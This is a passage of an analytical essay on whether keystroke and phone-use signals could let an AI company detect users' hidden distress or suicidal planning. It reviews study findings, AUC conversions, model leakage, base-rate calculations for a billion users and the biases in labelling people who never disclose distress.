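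The review's more consistent findings came from other signals. Depression was associated with less movement, later or more irregular sleep and less daytime light, while mania was associated with more activity and shorter sleep. Researchers mostly used wristbands, GPS and light sensors to measure these signals. An AI assistant ordinarily wouldn't have direct measurements of movement, sleep or light.

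### Seventy-four studies and no consistent feature

The broadest recent review, by Ren and colleagues, was published in October 2026 and covered 74 studies, 14 of which included keystrokes. No feature of typing or other phone use was associated with depression in the same direction across studies.

Studies have found opposite associations between mood and interkey delay, the time between keystrokes. In the first BiAffect study, longer delays were associated with more depression, as psychomotor slowing would predict. But in a study of adolescents that Braund and colleagues published in 2023, longer delays were associated with slightly less psychological distress. The correlation was −0.07, so delay accounted for about half a percent of the variance in distress. It was still statistically significant, because a large enough sample can make a very small association significant.

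Findings on when and how much people use their phones are no more consistent, which matters because an assistant's server always has some data of this kind. Several studies found that people with more screen time had more symptoms of depression, but others found no association. Two studies found that people who used their phones less in the daytime had higher PHQ-9 scores, but they found opposite associations for use at night. In one study, Android users who spent more time on shopping apps had lower scores, while iPhone users who opened such apps more often had higher scores.

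Studies that inferred sleep from phone use also had mixed results. A model based on when people locked and unlocked their screens had an AUC of 0.82 for depression. Another study used similar sleep features and classified only 56% of cases correctly.

No single keystroke feature has a dependable link with depression, but Ren and colleagues also found three studies in which models that combined several features had AUCs between 0.89 and 0.98. Two models were meant to detect a tendency to depression and one to detect changes in bipolar disorder. If these figures held for new users, such a model would rank distressed people above others about as well as many medical tests do.

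### Why models score higher than their features

Part of the gap could be real, because weak features can distinguish the groups better together than alone. Suppose depressed people and others differ on some feature by 0.2 standard deviations. With two groups of equal size, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.10, the top of the range that Carlier and colleagues found. If the feature follows a bell curve in both groups, it has an AUC of 0.56 on its own. Ten independent features of this strength, combined optimally, would separate the groups by 0.2 × √10 = 0.63 standard deviations and have an AUC of 0.67. Reaching an AUC of 0.90 would take about 82 such features.

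Typing is unlikely to provide 82 independent features. Many of the measures are nearly the same, such as the four delay measures in Braund and colleagues' 2025 study. A model that uses all four gains very little over one that uses only one of them.

Models can also find patterns that a simple correlation would miss. In the backspace study, depression was highest in the middle group, so a straight line fitted to the data would show little relationship. A model might also detect that slow typing matters only when corrections are frequent, or that symptoms appear differently in different patients. This flexibility also makes it easier for a model to fit chance patterns in the sample.

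Overfitting is a particular danger when a study has many features and few people. Among a dozen depressed volunteers, a few may happen to be fast typists who pause a lot and rarely use autocorrect. A flexible model can use that combination to identify them, but the combination will be useless for identifying depression in anyone else. Kutcher and colleagues describe one study of sleep and activity that used 130 features for 37 patients. None of the prediction studies they assessed had tested its model on an outside dataset, and they consider all of these studies preliminary.

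Small samples also make the AUC unstable. The depression study, one of the three high-scoring studies, had 11 patients and 14 controls. Each patient appears in 14 of the 154 patient-control pairs, so if one patient moved from the top of the ranking to the bottom, the AUC would fall by 0.09.

Typing studies can look larger than they are because they produce so many keystrokes. The first BiAffect study recorded nearly 10,000 key presses for each weekly mood rating. Researchers often apply a clinician's rating to all the data from the surrounding days or weeks, which gives a model thousands of labelled examples but adds no information about how the person felt on any of those days. Kutcher and colleagues found studies that went three months or longer between ratings, which is long enough for someone with bipolar disorder to go through an entire episode.

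Researchers also often use models and single-feature studies to answer different questions. Many of the models separate diagnosed patients from healthy volunteers, two groups that may differ in medication, age or daily routine as well as in mood. Knol and colleagues tried to distinguish one patient's bad days from her better ones, which is harder, so a low score on that task doesn't contradict a high score on the first.

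Findings on individual features differ partly because studies define those features differently. Zulueta and colleagues used the mean interkey delay, which was 0.69 seconds, and counted a new session only after five seconds without a key press. Their "slower typing" could therefore have been normal typing with more pauses of two or three seconds. Knol and colleagues used the median interkey delay and measured pauses separately, so the two results may describe different behaviour.

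Ren and colleagues add that results can differ between iPhone and Android users, and that studies often don't report enough detail to repeat the calculation. Only 31 of the 74 studies gave results for individual features. Twenty-two reanalysed existing research datasets, so some of their findings come from the same volunteers. If two papers agree because they used the same nine patients, for example, they provide little more evidence than one.

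## Why a difference between groups does not identify a person

Some of the links between typing and mood may well turn up again in another large sample. A distress detector needs much more than a repeatable link, because it has to tell which individuals are distressed. Researchers usually report the strength of a link as a correlation, which can be converted into an AUC.

### From a correlation to an AUC

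Suppose half the people in a study are distressed. Their interkey delays follow a bell curve that is as wide as everyone else's but centred a little higher. Let d be the gap between the two averages, in standard deviations. If r is the correlation between delay and being distressed, then

d = 2r ÷ √(1 − r²)

Now pick one person at random from each half. The difference between their delays averages d and has a standard deviation of √2, because both people vary. The distressed person therefore has the longer delay with probability

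AUC = Φ(d ÷ √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The last two columns of the table assume that the detector flags everyone above the midpoint between the two averages.

| Correlation (r) | Gap (d) | AUC | Distressed people flagged | Other people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 53% | 47% |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 54% | 46% |
| 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 57% | 43% |
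| 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.50 | 1.15 | 0.79 | 72% | 28% |
| 0.67 | 1.81 | 0.90 | 82% | 18% |

A correlation of 0.25 is respectable in psychology, but a detector that relied on it would flag 40% of people who are fine. At 0.07, the detector would be hardly better than a coin toss, even though a correlation that weak would be statistically significant in a study of 1,000 people (p ≈ 0.03).

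Most studies correlate typing with a symptom score rather than a yes-or-no label, so converting the correlation to an AUC is only approximate. If researchers split the scores into two groups at the median, a correlation of 0.25 falls to about 0.20 and the AUC falls to 0.61. Comparing very ill people with healthy ones, and leaving out everyone in between, can raise the AUC. *Using wearable data to detect depression severity across clinical and non-clinical samples* studied mostly healthy people and outpatients with diagnosed depression. It warns that its model may be less precise for milder or emerging symptoms, which many distressed users of an assistant would have.

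### Typing after a trauma

Short, An and colleagues (2026), in *Smartphone Keystroke Biomarkers as Predictors of Adverse Neuropsychiatric Sequelae After Trauma*, looked for links between typing and symptoms in a much larger sample than most such studies use. Their data came from AURORA, a study that recruited patients at 27 US emergency departments, most of them after a car crash. They hoped to identify survivors who would develop lasting problems early enough to help them.

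The typing analysis included 1,072 of the 3,445 enrolled patients, all with Android phones, since iPhone users could opt out of keyboard recording. They installed an app from Mindstrong that recorded typing and scrolling in every app they used, and for eight weeks they answered short questionnaires about ten kinds of symptoms. From the app's 943 variables, the researchers kept the 50 with the strongest correlations. They looked for associations in half of the data and checked them in the other half.

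In comparisons between people, slower typing was associated with more pain (correlations of about 0.22 to 0.25). People who were slower to move from a letter to the space bar had more "reexperiencing", such as flashbacks (0.18), and people who scrolled more slowly had more mental fatigue (0.18 to 0.19). These correlations correspond to AUCs between 0.60 and 0.64.

Depression and anxiety were among the ten kinds of symptoms, but neither had a significant association with typing or scrolling that was replicated in the second half of the data. This matters more for a distress detector than the result for pain does. Pain may also be a special case, because someone who hurt a wrist in a crash will type slowly whatever their mood.

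The associations for change within a person were much weaker, between 0.07 and 0.10 for pain and between 0.07 and 0.09 for disturbed sleep. The abstract and the results table are inconsistent for four other kinds of symptoms.

| Symptom | Within-person correlation in the abstract | In the results table |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperarousal (being constantly on edge) | 0.02–0.04 | 0.07–0.10 |
| Reexperiencing | 0.02–0.04 | 0.07–0.09 |
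| Mental fatigue | 0.02–0.04 | 0.06–0.07 |
| Somatic (bodily) symptoms | 0.02 | 0.06–0.10 |

The abstract's figures may be a copying error, since the p-values in the same table also run from 0.02 to 0.04. Which set of figures is correct makes little practical difference, because the lower ones correspond to AUCs of 0.51 to 0.52 and the higher ones to AUCs of 0.53 to 0.56.

### Checking the claim that typing could screen patients

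Short and colleagues also tested whether each typing or scrolling measure could predict which patients would get worse. They counted a patient as worse if a symptom was more severe at six months than in the first week. The table gives the range across these measures. The negative predictive value is the share of patients the measure did not flag who did not get worse, and the last column gives the share of all patients who did not get worse.

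| Symptom | Sensitivity | Specificity | Negative predictive value | Did not get worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperarousal | 50–54% | 47–52% | 43–49% | 48% |
| Reexperiencing | 50–56% | 46–54% | 52–59% | 53% |
| Disturbed sleep | 50–53% | 46–52% | 42–47% | 45% |
| Mental fatigue | 49–56% | 50–56% | 74–76% | 72% |
| Pain | 36–46% | 54–65% | 75–79% | 77% |
| Somatic symptoms | 42–54% | 52–57% | 76–80% | 77% |

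If a test flags people at random, its sensitivity and specificity add up to 100%. The best measure for any symptom had a total of 109%, and some measures fell below 100%.

The paper nevertheless suggests that typing could serve as an initial screen for mental fatigue, pain and somatic symptoms, because the negative predictive values for these were high. But these were also the three symptoms that got worse in the fewest patients. Pain got worse in 159 of 692 patients (23%), so predicting that nobody's pain would get worse would be right 77% of the time without any typing data.

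One of the better measures for pain had a sensitivity of 44% and a specificity of 61%. It would flag about 70 of the 159 patients who got worse and 208 of the 533 who did not. Of the 414 patients it left unflagged, 325 (79%) did not get worse. Learning that a patient was unflagged could raise a doctor's estimate of the chance of a good outcome from 77% to 79%. The positive predictive values for recovery that the paper cites are also high because 77% of patients recovered from pain by this definition.

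The test has other weaknesses. Around the six-month mark, between 49% and 61% of the symptom scores were missing, and the researchers used a statistical model to fill them in. Any increase in severity, however small, counted as getting worse, which would make the outcome hard to predict even from a good signal. Short and colleagues accept that typing may not be enough on its own and propose combining it with other kinds of data. That could work, but they would need new data, because nearly all of their own measures are versions of typing speed.

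### When people and groups show opposite patterns

Fast typists tend to make fewer typos than slow ones because they have had more practice. But a person who types faster than they usually do tends to make more typos. *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, 2018) uses this example to explain how a correlation across a group can reverse within each person.

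Suppose Ana makes 2 typos per 100 words when she types 70 words a minute, and 4 when she hurries and types 80. Ben makes 6 when he types 30 words a minute, and 8 when he hurries and types 40. Overall, faster typing goes with fewer typos in these four observations. A program that learned this pattern would predict fewer typos when Ben hurries, but he makes more.

A similar reversal might occur with mood and typing speed. If older people type more slowly and are less depressed than younger people, slow typists will look less depressed as a group, even if each of them types more slowly in a bad week. In *Association Between the Severity of Depressive Symptoms and Human-Smartphone Interactions*, Yang, Knights and colleagues (2023) separated differences between people from changes within each person, using a year of data from 142 Mindstrong patients with serious mental illness. All four researchers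 worked for Mindstrong.

Every 60 days, the patients rated how often they had felt down in the past two weeks on a scale from 0 to 4. The researchers compared these ratings with phone use over the same two weeks. They split each measure of phone use into the patient's own average and the difference from that average, and included both in one statistical model.

Patients had lower mood when the intervals between their keystrokes were longer than usual for them (coefficient 0.88, p = 0.047). Patients who were slow typists in general were not more depressed than others, and the negative coefficient for that comparison (−0.42, p = 0.50) is not evidence that they were less depressed. Most studies would have missed the difference between these two results because they don't separate changes within patients from differences between them. The simple correlation between typing interval and low mood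 was 0.05 within patients, −0.05 between patients, and −0.03 when the two were combined.

The within-person result is fragile too. The researchers tested five measures of phone use, each split into two parts, against two symptoms, making 20 tests. Three passed the usual significance threshold, when about one would be expected to pass by chance. A correlation of 0.05 corresponds to an AUC of only 0.53. Phone use between midnight and 6 a.m., which an assistant's server could partly observe, was not associated with either symptom in either part.

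These studies differ on whether correlations are stronger between people or within the same person over time. They were stronger between people in AURORA and in Ross and colleagues' comparison of typing speed with a cognitive test, but Yang and colleagues found a link between typing and low mood only within people. An engineer therefore can't estimate one kind of correlation by applying a standard reduction to the other.

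Fisher and colleagues measured how much individuals differ, using six existing datasets in which people had repeatedly reported their feelings or had their heart rate and breathing recorded. In one dataset, 78 people, some of them with depression or anxiety disorders, answered questions four times a day for 30 days. The correlation between depressed mood and loss of pleasure averaged 0.75 across people at any one moment, but 0.47 within each person over time, with a standard deviation of 0.23. These two main symptoms of depression rose and fell together in some people and were nearly independent in others.

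Across nine such comparisons, the correlations for individuals were spread two to four times as widely as those for groups. This comparison is slightly unfair, because every group correlation included the same people, so those were bound to be similar. But the spread among individuals is too large to be chance, which would produce a standard deviation of around 0.07 with about 130 answers per person.

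A pattern in a group holds for each member only if everyone follows the same statistical model and that model stays the same over time. Mistry, Branigan and colleagues (2026) set out these conditions in *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*. In brain scans of more than 4,000 children doing a reaction task, they found that many links between brain activity and performance differed or even reversed when measured within each child instead of between children. Typing probably meets neither condition, because people learned to type in different ways and change phones every few years.

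Research on location data has the same gap between finding a group difference and identifying a person, although the correlations across people are better established. *The Relation Between Passively Collected GPS Mobility Metrics and Depressive Symptoms* (Terhorst et al., 2024) pooled 19 studies with 2,930 participants. People who travelled shorter distances had more symptoms of depression (r = −0.25), and people who spent more time at home had slightly more (r = 0.10). Using travel distance alone to detect depression would therefore give an AUC of about 0.64.

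A clinician who wants to know whether a patient is getting worse needs correlations within people, but only three of the studies reported them, and their results were too different to pool. The correlations the review did pool may be too high, because 15 of the 19 studies were too small to detect a correlation of 0.20 reliably, and the review found signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished.

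### Testing a model on the people who trained it

Mistakes in testing can make a weak detector look excellent. Researchers normally build a model with part of their data and test it on the rest. If records from the same person end up in both parts, the model can score well by recognising that person rather than detecting distress.

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, explain this with an imaginary study of Parkinson's disease and walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person is measured ten times. When the model is tested on people who were not in its training data, its accuracy is about 50%, because the slow healthy person looks ill and the fast patient looks healthy. When it is trained on nine of each person's measurements and tested on the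 tenth, its accuracy is 100%. Every training measurement of 0.4 metres per second comes from the same healthy person, so the model labels that speed healthy, but this would not help it classify a fifth person.

Saeb and colleagues then reviewed 62 studies that used phones or wearable sensors to predict medical outcomes. In 28 of them (45%), the same people were in the training and test data. The median error rate in these studies was 5.6%, compared with 13% in studies that kept people separate. Some of that gap could be due to differences between the conditions studied, but the researchers got a similar result when they applied both methods to one dataset. They used phone motion sensors to recognise what 30 people were doing, and the error rate was about 2% when the same people were in the training and test data and 7% when they were not. Other researchers cited the flawed studies about as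 often as the sound ones.

*Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* shows the mechanism with recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The researchers trained a program to recognise individual people, without any information about who was depressed. They then replaced each name it produced with that person's diagnosis, which gave a perfect AUC of 1 for depression. A normal model, tested on new people, still had an AUC of 0.96, so this kind of leakage can exaggerate a real signal as well as create a false one.

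The loss can be much greater. In *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026), a model that estimated the severity of Parkinson's disease did no better on new patients than giving every patient the average score.

Many papers don't give enough detail to rule out such mistakes. According to *Smart Devices and Multimodal Systems for Mental Health Monitoring*, about 35% of papers on tracking depression or anxiety over time did not make clear whether researchers had processed the training and test data separately. In a milder version of this mistake, AURORA's researchers chose the 50 most promising variables before they divided the data, so the half they used for checking had already influenced the choice.

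Separating people is also not enough if there are very few of them. In *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, Alve (2026) simulated studies in which the data had no connection with illness. Treating every stretch of data as if it came from a different person produced a "significant" result in 70% to 80% of these studies, and adding more participants did not reduce the rate. In another simulation, picking the best of eight models and then testing it as though it had been the only one produced a false positive 24% of the time.

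Alve also analysed real smartphone data from 38 students, seven of whom had PHQ-9 scores of at least 10. The model's AUC was 0.64, which was not significantly better than guessing. It flagged three students and was right about one, so it missed six of the seven. The same method reached an AUC of 0.93 on data from wrist-worn motion sensors, which compared 23 patients with 32 healthy people, so it can detect a real difference, at least when the groups are far apart.

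### Moving to a new population

Even a model that works for new people in the same study may fail elsewhere. Volunteers in one study often attend the same university in the same term, and a model can learn to rely on habits that are informative only in that setting. Being awake at 3 a.m. during exams may be normal for students but unusual for teachers.

*PULSE* (2026) describes the results of GLOBEM, a benchmark in which researchers tested 18 algorithms on four datasets from phones and wearables. Many performed close to chance when trained to detect depression on one dataset and tested on another. *OAK-Mind* (Ji, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar finding by Müller and colleagues, whose predictions of depression from location data were much less accurate in a large, varied sample than in a small sample of students.

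Few studies include this kind of check. *From smartphone data to clinically relevant predictions* (2024) reviewed 24 studies of depression with 9,801 participants and found moderate performance and a lack of testing on outside data.

Averages across studies can hide how much the results depend on the setting. *The Role of Digital Biomarkers in Physiological Signal-Based Depression Assessment* (Lee, Kang and Lee, 2026) pooled five studies of physical activity and found that depressed people moved 0.71 standard deviations less on average, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.69. But the estimated range for what a new study might find ran from 2.18 standard deviations less movement to 0.71 more. In some settings, a detector that treated inactivity as a sign of depression could therefore do worse than chance.

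An AI company that used a model trained on data from research keyboards would face a bigger change of setting than any of these, because people use its chat box in dozens of languages and on many kinds of device. The company could train a model on its own users instead, but it would first have to find out which of them were distressed.

### Comparing users with their own past

Many of these problems arise from comparing people with strangers, so a detector could instead compare each user with their own past. For example, it could calculate the user's median interkey delay each week, separately for each device. After eight weeks, it would have a personal baseline of the user's typical delay and how much it normally varies.

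Suppose the eight weekly figures, sorted by size, are 195, 198, 199, 200, 202, 205, 207 and 210 ms. Their median is 201 ms and their median absolute deviation is 3.5 ms. Multiplying this deviation by 1.48 puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation and gives 5.2 ms. If the user's delay in the ninth week is 215 ms, it is 14 ms above the baseline, or 2.7 times the user's normal variation. For another user with the same median but four times the variation, the same slowdown would be only 0.7 times the normal variation and wouldn't stand out.

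The company would then have to decide how large a change should trigger a flag. If weekly delays follow a bell curve, a typical user will exceed twice the normal variation by chance about once a year on each measure. The company could reduce these false alarms by requiring several measures to change together, or by waiting for two unusual weeks in a row, but a user in a crisis may need help sooner than that.

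The baseline also has to change over time, because people get used to new keyboards and take up new work. If the detector updates the baseline quickly, it will treat a depression that develops over two months as normal and never flag it. If it updates slowly, it may keep flagging a contented user for months after they start a new job.

Even if all this works, the detector has only found that someone's typing has changed. To interpret the change as distress, it could use the average within-person link found in other people, but in AURORA that link was no higher than about 0.10. Or it could use the user's own mood ratings to learn what distress looks like for them. That may work well for some people, given how widely individuals differed in Fisher and colleagues' data.

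However, an 80% chance of detecting a within-person correlation of 0.3 would require about 85 ratings from one user, and a correlation of 0.10 would require nearly 800. A user who filled in a PHQ-9 every two weeks would need more than three years to provide even 85. If they answered honestly, they would have disclosed their distress in the questionnaires long before the detector had enough data.

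Some evidence suggests that personalised models do better. *Use of Mobile Sensing Data for Longitudinal Monitoring and Prediction of Depression* found nine studies that followed depressed patients for at least 12 weeks. Four reported accuracies of 81% to 91% in predicting depression, with higher accuracy for models that were personalised or combined several kinds of data. However, the review found a lack of studies that confirmed the results for individual patients.

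Kutcher and colleagues describe a year-long study of bipolar disorder in which patients' phone use changed in the week or two before an episode of depression. The signals included outgoing calls, the number of people patients talked to and how long the screen was on. The findings were inconsistent across measures and time windows, and an assistant would not have access to most of the data.

Language models may reduce the need for training data. Ji and colleagues gave a language model a person's sensor data from two periods at least 50 days apart, along with background knowledge from the research literature, and asked whether the person's depression or anxiety had improved, stayed the same or got worse. The system matched or beat conventional models trained on labelled examples from other people, without any such training itself. But it needed data on sleep, activity and location as well as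 phone use. It also started from a questionnaire that the person had already completed, which is not available for a user who has told nobody about their distress.

Researchers who test personal models must avoid another form of leakage. Saeb and colleagues recommend training on earlier data and testing on later data from the same person. If researchers shuffle the days before splitting them, Tuesday may be in the training data and Wednesday in the test data. Both days belong to the same depressive episode and may share one PHQ-9 score, so the model can do well just by matching Wednesday to Tuesday.

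Personal baselines also don't help with new users, and someone who buys a new phone loses much of their baseline because a different screen or autocorrect system can change every measure at once. When two people share an account, their combined typing may vary so much that a bad week for either of them doesn't stand out.

A user who breaks a wrist will type far more slowly than usual, and the detector may flag them as distressed within days. They may be distressed, but the detector would have been just as likely to flag them if they weren't.

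## How many users would be wrongly flagged

A company can estimate how many of its flags would be wrong before it builds a detector. It needs the detector's sensitivity, its specificity and the base rate of the state it is looking for. Bayes' rule combines them:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The numerator is the share of all users whom the detector flags correctly, and the denominator is the share whom it flags at all.

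The same rule is easier to use with odds. A detector's *likelihood ratio*, sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), is how many times more likely it is to flag a distressed user than one who is not distressed. The odds that a flagged user is distressed are the odds before the flag multiplied by this ratio. If one user in ten is distressed, the odds are 1 to 9. A flag from a detector with a likelihood ratio of 8 raises them to 8 to 9, a probability of 47%.

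### How common suicidal planning is among users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best-known base rate. It estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". It also estimates that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups. OpenAI described these as initial estimates that might change materially.

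OpenAI doesn't seem to have updated the figure. In September, NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) still used it to estimate that more than a million people a week discuss suicide and self-harm with ChatGPT. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026).

The number of users is also approximate. OpenAI now reports about 1.2 billion a week, according to Press.pl's *OpenAI*, but Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out that someone with several accounts or devices may be counted more than once. If we assume one billion users, 0.15% is 1.5 million people.

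The 0.15% figure has two weaknesses as a base rate for a silent detector. First, it comes from another detector, and OpenAI says it had to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of these conversations. If its system wrongly counted one user in 2,000, a third of the 1.5 million would be mistakes. Second, the figure covers explicit indicators, so most of these users have probably disclosed their distress. A typing detector is meant to find people who haven't, and nobody knows how many there are.

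### The calculation for a billion users

A detector with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag 1.2 million of the 1.5 million users with signs of suicidal planning. It would also flag 10% of the other 998.5 million users, or about 100 million people, so only 1.2% of its flags would be correct.

This conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact base rate. If the true rate were 0.45%, three times as high, only 3.5% of flags would be right.

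Checking 101 million flags a week by hand, at one minute each, would take about 42,000 people working full time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that already can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review.

For half the flags to be right, the detector could make only 1.2 million wrong ones, which requires a specificity of 99.88%. Raising the threshold would increase specificity but lower sensitivity. If scores follow bell curves, as in the earlier conversion from correlations, the example detector has an AUC of 0.93. With a threshold high enough for half its flags to be right, it would find only about 5% of the people it is meant to detect. To find 80% of them with half its flags still right, it would need an AUC of about 0.997.

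Typing alone is unlikely to get close to that. In AURORA, the study of trauma patients, the symptom most strongly linked to typing was pain, and that link corresponded to an AUC of 0.64. At a specificity of 90%, a detector with this AUC has a sensitivity of 22%. It would correctly flag 330,000 people and wrongly flag 100 million, so about one flag in 300 would be right. A stricter threshold wouldn't solve this, because for half the flags to be right, it would have to be 13 standard deviations above the average user's score, which nobody would reach.

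The results look much better if the target is milder distress. Suppose that 10% of users are distressed in this broader sense.

| Target | Detector | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Distressed users missed | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning (0.15%) | AUC 0.93 | 1.2 million | 100 million | 0.3 million | 1.2% |
| Suicidal planning (0.15%) | AUC 0.64 | 0.33 million | 100 million | 1.2 million | 0.3% |
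| Milder distress (10%) | AUC 0.93 | 80 million | 90 million | 20 million | 47% |
| Milder distress (10%) | AUC 0.64 | 22 million | 90 million | 78 million | 20% |

The number of wrong flags hardly changes, because at least 90% of users are not distressed under either definition. The results improve because the milder definition includes many more people. A company therefore can't test a detector on milder distress and then treat its flags as signs of a suicidal crisis.

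### How well models predict suicide from medical records

Researchers have tried for years to predict suicide from much richer data than typing. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies, most of which used health records, insurance claims or national registers. They included cohort studies, which follow a whole group of people, and case-control studies, which select people who have harmed themselves and compare them with people who haven't.

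| Outcome and design | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, cohort | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 6% |
| Self-harm, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 17% |
| Suicide or self-harm, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 93% | 9% |
| Self-harm, case-control | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 16% |

The earlier example was generous in assuming a detector about as good as the case-control models, with an AUC of 0.93. In the cohort studies, which are closer to real use, models missed more than half of the people who went on to harm themselves or die by suicide.

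The last column uses yearly base rates of 0.7% for suicide, 2.1% for self-harm and 1.6% for either, which come from cohorts that include many psychiatric patients. About 0.01% of the general population dies by suicide each year. Spittal and colleagues calculate that, at this rate, one in 1,000 people flagged by a model with a likelihood ratio of 10, slightly better than any of their pooled results, would die by suicide within a year. They conclude that these models are not accurate enough for screening or for deciding who should get intensive treatment. They judged only three of the 53 studies to have a low risk of bias.

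Case-control studies can report very high positive predictive values because the researchers choose the base rate. In one Turkish study in the review, 45% of the 218 participants were emergency patients who had attempted suicide, and the rest were healthy. Of the people the model flagged, 84% had attempted suicide. With the same sensitivity and specificity but a base rate of 0.15%, that figure would be 0.9%.

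The models in the review predict events months ahead, while an AI company's distress detector would look for a person's current state, which may be easier. However, the base rate is lower over a shorter period. About 6.5% of patients harm themselves in the year after leaving a psychiatric hospital, but only 2.1% in the first four weeks.

Reviews of models for young people and for self-injury also report respectable AUCs. *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents* gives a pooled AUC of 0.84 for suicide attempts. Wen, Luo and Wang (2026), in *Can machine learning predict non-suicidal self-injury?*, found an AUC of 0.83 for models that combine several algorithms. In *Machine learning–based prediction of suicide attempts among adolescents*, a national study, the best model had an AUC of 0.87 and was 96% accurate. But it identified only 30% of the adolescents who had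 attempted suicide, and only 27% of those it flagged had done so. These figures imply that just under 3% of the sample had attempted suicide, so a model that flagged nobody would have been 97% accurate.

### Uses that tolerate wrong flags

A weak detector could still help track distress across a population, because that doesn't require knowing who is distressed. Suppose the detector with an AUC of 0.64 runs on a billion users, and milder distress rises from 10% to 12%. The share of users it flags would rise from 11.19% to 11.43%, or 2.4 million more users. With so many users, random variation would be far too small to explain the change.

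But a change in the error rate could also explain the extra flags. If a keyboard update raised the share of users wrongly flagged from 10% to 10.3%, it would add slightly more flags than the rise in distress would. Researchers using such statistics would need to keep checking the detector against a sample of people whose state they had assessed another way.

The company could also use a weak detector to decide who sees a small offer of help, such as a link to a helpline. This is worthwhile if the benefit to distressed users outweighs the annoyance to people flagged by mistake. For suicidal planning, the weak detector would make about 300 wrong flags for each correct one. That rate might be acceptable for a link that people can ignore, but would be indefensible for a call to the police.

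But if the offer is so harmless that 300 people can see it unnecessarily for each one who needs it, the company could probably show it to everyone. That would mean 666 unnecessary offers for each necessary one, about twice as many, but it would reach all 1.5 million people who need it instead of 330,000. The company also wouldn't have to analyze anyone's typing. The case for a weak detector is better when an offer is too intrusive to show everyone but mild enough to show to many people who don't need it, such as a question about how the user is feeling.

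The benefit may also be smaller for the users the detector is meant to find. ChatGPT may suggest that users who seem suicidal name a trusted contact. The psychologist Jennifer Lockman told NPR that people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts may be more reluctant to respond to such a suggestion.

### Testing a detector on people who stay silent

All these calculations assume that the company knows the detector's sensitivity, but it doesn't know it for users who hide their distress. Researchers usually find out who is distressed by asking, so they label anyone who hides it "not distressed". They then train the detector to treat that person's behaviour as normal, and when they test it, they count a correct flag on that person as a mistake.

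Suppose 100 of 1,000 volunteers are distressed, but only 40 admit it on a questionnaire. Detector B performs as well as detector A on those 40 and on the 900 people who are not distressed, but it is much better at finding the 60 who hide their distress.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags among the 40 who admit distress | 32 | 32 |
| Flags among the 60 who hide it | 12 | 48 |
| Flags among the 900 others | 90 | 90 |
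| Sensitivity in the study's results | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity in the study's results | 89% | 86% |
| True sensitivity | 44% | 80% |

The study would make detector A look better, so the developers would probably choose it, even though it misses most of the people they built it to find.

We can't assume that users who don't disclose distress behave like those who do. They may slow down and lose sleep in the same way, but someone hiding distress from colleagues may work hard to keep to their usual routine, and someone who uses an assistant only for spreadsheets may show few changes in how they use it.

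Software can search millions of chats for statements of distress, and an AI company might use these as labels to train its detector. But people who write about their feelings may pause and delete more because such messages are hard to write, so the detector might learn to recognise emotional writing instead of distress. It would then work best on users whose words had already revealed their distress.

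The choice of label also determines which people a study misses. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but didn't tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. She died by suicide. Labels based on a therapist's assessment could have missed her suicidal thoughts, which labels based on her chats would have included. Both kinds of label would miss people who tell neither a therapist nor a chatbot.

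Researchers could partly solve this by recruiting users for a confidential questionnaire and testing the detector only on those who have never mentioned distress to the assistant. This would measure how well it finds people who are silent in their chats but willing to tell a researcher. Researchers could also follow users over time, ask those who later disclose distress when it began, and test the detector on the weeks before they disclosed it. Both methods still leave out people who never tell anybody.

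Medical records can provide labels that don't depend on what people say in a survey. Spittal and colleagues excluded studies with self-reported outcomes and counted only suicides and hospital-treated self-harm. An AI company would have to link its users' accounts to their medical records to do the same, and these labels would miss most distressed people, who never harm themselves badly enough to need a hospital.

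Researchers could also interview a random sample of both flagged and unflagged users. Interviewing only flagged users would show how many flags were right, but not how many people the detector had missed. For rare states, the unflagged sample would have to be very large. With the stronger detector, 10,000 interviews with unflagged users would find about three people with signs of suicidal planning, compared with about 240 with milder distress, which is enough for a useful estimate. The results would still depend on people answering honestly.

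Researchers can encourage honest answers with a *randomised response* survey, in which each person secretly tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads and tells the truth if it lands tails. If 10% of people are distressed, about 55% will answer "yes", but nobody can be sure from a "yes" that the person who gave it is distressed. Researchers could survey flagged and unflagged users separately to estimate the rate of distress in each group and, from that, the detector's true sensitivity. They would need large samples, because the coin adds a lot of noise, and participants would have to trust the method. The individual answers also wouldn't be reliable enough to use as training labels.

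### People whose typing is unusual for other reasons

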